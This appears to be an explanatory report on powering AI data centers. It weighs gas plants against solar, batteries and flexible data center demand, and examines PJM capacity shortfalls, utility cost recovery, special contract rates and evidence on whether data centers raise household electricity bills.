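Solar farms take 12 to 18 months to build once they have land, permits and a grid connection. But ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that wind and solar construction can't keep up with the speed and scale that technology companies want. Scale is a problem in the Texas example because its 3.64 GW of solar would take about 66 average-sized farms and is almost a third of the solar capacity that opened nationwide in the first half of 2026. A utility can open those farms in stages, though, and the first could be running years before a newly ordered gas plant.

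### Reliability when the grid is under strain

Gas plants are more dependable than wind or solar when supply is tightest, but several often fail at once. PJM's planners count on only 78 percent of a combined-cycle plant's capacity and 63 percent of a peaker's, because severe cold can cut off fuel and break equipment at many plants on the same night. The Texas figure of 89 percent is based on ordinary breakdowns, and Texas planners allow for extreme cold separately, so the example probably slightly overstates how dependable gas is.

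Four-hour batteries are much better at covering a short evening peak than a long cold spell. This probably explains much of why planners count on 93 percent of a battery's capacity in Texas but only 55 percent in PJM. The Texas figure comes from afternoon hours, and a two-day winter storm would be much harder for batteries to cover.

PJM is already short of capacity. It holds auctions in which power plants and customers willing to cut their use compete for payments to be available in a future year. For the year starting June 2028, PJM (2026) secured 138.3 GW in the auction and another 10.9 GW from utilities that arrange their own supply. It still fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement, even though the price reached the maximum federal regulators allow.

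### Data centers that cut their use

PJM has plenty of power for most of the year. Its customers used an average of about 94 GW in the first half of 2026, and it has secured 149 GW for 2028. The shortage is limited to hours when demand is highest or many plants have broken down.

PJM's forecast for 2028 includes 21.5 GW of data center demand at the peak, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). If those data centers could cut their use by about a third during the worst hours, they would roughly close the 6.8 GW gap without new plants. They could do this by delaying work such as AI training, moving it to another region, or switching to batteries or backup generators, though diesel generators would add to local air pollution.

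The savings are modest compared with what a data center costs. Suppose a 1 GW data center agrees to cut 250 MW for up to 100 hours a year, which is less than half a percent of its energy. Lazard reports that PJM puts the cost of new firm capacity at $5.50 per kilowatt per month, after subtracting what a plant would earn from selling energy. The cut therefore saves the grid about $16.5 million a year, or $660 for each MWh the data center gives up. If the data center cost $40 billion, most of it for chips, each MWh of computing has to bring in more than $1,100 for the owner to recover that investment over five years.

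On that basis, an owner would rather pay for the capacity than leave chips idle. But delaying a task costs less than losing it, and the owner may gain much more if agreeing to cut its power use gets the data center connected sooner. Opening a year earlier would be worth billions of dollars to this owner if it has customers for the computing.

This option also carries the least financial risk for other customers, because they don't have to pay for a power plant built for the data center if it closes. But the data center still needs energy for the other 8,660 hours of the year, and a grid operator has to be confident that it will cut its use during a three-day freeze.

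### The case for gas

Supporters of gas say data centers need steady power and gas plants can run continuously. American Action Forum's *AI Data Center Power Surge* adds that gas projects are more likely to be finished. From 2000 to 2018, 32 percent of gas projects seeking a grid connection reached operation, compared with 14 percent of solar projects. Gas projects are also much cheaper to connect to the grid, and developers can often build them near existing gas pipelines.

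Supporters also argue that speed matters strategically. The White House has called the AI race a national imperative, according to The Straits Times. If being a year late means losing ground to China, paying more for power that arrives sooner could make sense.

Critics reply that a mixed grid can supply steady power without a plant that runs all day. They also doubt that gas plants can still be built quickly, given the wait for turbines. Existing pipelines help only if they have spare capacity, and Lazard lists a lack of it among the pressures on the industry. The strategic argument supports whatever can deliver power soonest, which in many places could be solar farms, batteries or a flexible data center.

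### The case against gas

The price of fuel is the critics' best economic argument. In the Texas example, a $1 rise in the gas price adds about $46 million a year to the cost of running the plant. A solar farm has no fuel cost, so most of its lifetime cost is known when it opens. A utility can buy gas in advance to limit the risk of price rises, but rarely for the 30 years or more that a plant may run.

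Critics also point to the rising price of turbines and to cheaper clean power. But wind and solar are also getting more expensive. In the past year, Lazard's average cost rose 18 percent for solar, 11 percent for onshore wind, and 15 percent for combined-cycle gas. The average for solar is still about a quarter lower than for gas, but that comparison excludes the cost of backup.

Gas is cleaner than coal, as its supporters say, but that helps only where a new gas plant replaces coal power. Several states have decided to limit emissions from the power that data centers use. ABC News reports that Minnesota and Oregon told regulators to make sure this power fits the states' emissions goals. Michigan gives its sales tax exemption only to large data centers that get 90 percent of their energy from clean sources within six years.

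Utilities make money by building power plants and power lines. This gives them a reason to prefer a new plant to having a data center cut its power use, but it also lets them raise money for large projects quickly.

### How customers pay for a utility's plant

In about a third of states, mostly in the Southeast and Mountain West, regulators still set prices that let a utility recover the cost of its power plants plus a fixed return, according to an opinion essay in Heatmap. The utility pays to build the plant, then charges customers for it over the plant's life.

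Suppose a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for $2.5 billion and recovers the cost over 30 years. Customers repay about $83 million of that each year, plus a return on the part not yet repaid. At 8.6 percent, the rate Heatmap gives for the New York utility Con Edison's grid investments, the return is $215 million in the first year. So the plant adds about $298 million to customers' bills that year, plus fuel and upkeep. The payment falls by about $7 million each year as the balance shrinks.

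Utilities can raise money more cheaply under this system because investors face little risk. Heatmap contrasts Con Edison's 8.6 percent with the 12 to 15 percent that NRG, which sells into competitive markets, wants before it will build or buy a plant. But customers bear much of the risk of a bad decision. In the 1970s, utilities kept building plants after demand slowed, and customers paid for them.

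Regulators can stop a utility from passing some costs on to customers. Georgia Power's Vogtle nuclear expansion cost more than twice its original budget, and regulators let the utility recover no more than $7.5 billion from customers. Even so, the project left many customers angry about their bills.

### Special rates and long contracts

The main danger with data centers is that the customer leaves before the plant is paid off. If the data center in this example signs a 15-year contract and then closes, the utility still has $1.25 billion to recover. It can try to find another large customer or ask regulators to let it charge its other customers. Moody's has warned that utilities could build too much for demand that never appears or doesn't last as long as the plant, according to Utility Dive.

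Many utilities now put data centers on special rates, which typically require a long contract, a deposit, a fee for leaving early and a minimum monthly payment whether or not the data center uses the power. S&P Global reports that Ohio regulators approved such a rate for the utility AEP Ohio to protect other customers from the cost of underused equipment.

A special rate protects other customers fully only if the data center's owner can keep paying and the contract lasts as long as the debt. A 20-year contract would leave $833 million of the $2.5 billion unpaid. If a small developer went bankrupt, a guarantee from a large company such as Microsoft would be worth far more than the developer's promise.

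Solar farms and batteries carry some of the same risk, but a utility can build them in stages and stop if demand falls short. With a combined-cycle plant, the utility has to commit most of the money years before it knows how much power the data center will use.

### The Moody's estimate

Moody's expects data centers to need 45 GW of new plants through 2030, which it estimates will cost $110 billion to build, according to The Straits Times. That is about $2.4 billion per GW. The plants could add $25 to $30 billion a year to the country's electricity costs. Data centers would pay up to $15 billion of that directly, for plants on their own sites.

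That leaves at least $10 to $15 billion a year. Households would pay only part of this, because data centers also pay for grid power through their rates. If utilities spread the cost evenly over all US electricity use in 2030, which EPRI forecasts at about 4,650 TWh, it would add 0.2 to 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $22 to $32 more.

The actual cost would be spread much less evenly, because it depends on each state's rules and on where the data centers are. The $15 billion also looks like an upper limit, because it is at least half of the added cost, although on-site plants make up only about 30 percent of the capacity.

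### Higher bills in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centers can raise other people's bills comes from PJM. Its capacity auction pays the same price to old and new plants, so extra demand raises the price paid to every plant. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated what the auctions would have cost without data centers. It attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

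The firm's president, Joe Bowring, told Industrial Info Resources that "this is a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint." PJM serves about 67 million people, so the $6.3 billion comes to about $94 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

Customers are getting little new supply for this money so far. Power Magazine reports that only 525 MW of the capacity in the latest auction, less than half a percent of the total, came from new or upgraded plants. Most of the extra money goes to owners of existing plants. High prices are supposed to encourage new construction, but developers can't respond quickly if they have to wait years for turbines and grid connections.

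Data centers explain only part of the rise in PJM's wholesale power cost, which went from $76 per MWh in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. The monitor attributes $11 of the 2026 cost to the effect of data centers on capacity prices. Energy itself, which was especially expensive in January, accounted for more than $23 of the rise. Data centers may have caused some of that too, but the monitor's calculation covers only capacity.

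The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction. They would then pay for the new plants they need, and their demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else.

### When new demand lowers rates

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone. Suppose a utility has $2 billion a year in fixed costs, such as power lines and plants it has already built, and sells 20 TWh. Its fixed costs are $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 7 TWh of sales:

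| Outcome | Fixed costs per MWh |
|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 |
| New plants and lines add $400 million a year | $89 |
| New plants and lines add $900 million a year | $107 |
| They add $400 million, but the data center uses only 3 TWh | $104 |

The average cost per MWh falls only if the new equipment costs less per MWh sold than the old and the data center uses enough power. Even then, households benefit only if regulators pass on the savings.

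There is some evidence that this has happened. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, an EPRI study by Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), compared states from 2015 to 2024 and found that doubling data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 3.5 percent. They estimate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered average residential prices by roughly 6 percent.

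Comparing states directly could be misleading, because companies may build data centers where power is already cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Companies later ran fiber-optic cables along those highways, which attracted data centers, but the plan should otherwise have little effect on electricity prices today. The method is clever, but it depends on that last assumption. The researchers adjusted for population and economic activity, but highways could still affect power prices in ways they missed. The comparison also includes only about fifty states.

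Other studies are less clear. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly on average after the first data centers arrived in a group of counties. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote "It could go either way" about the effect on rates in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025).

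The EPRI findings are hard to apply to the 2026 gas plans. Watten and colleagues warn that their results come from a period when data centers were smaller and utilities could add supply at a reasonable cost. New gas plants now cost much more, equipment is scarce, and some of the expected demand may not appear. In PJM, added demand now seems to raise prices. A utility with spare capacity and a firm contract could still lower its other customers' rates by serving a data center.
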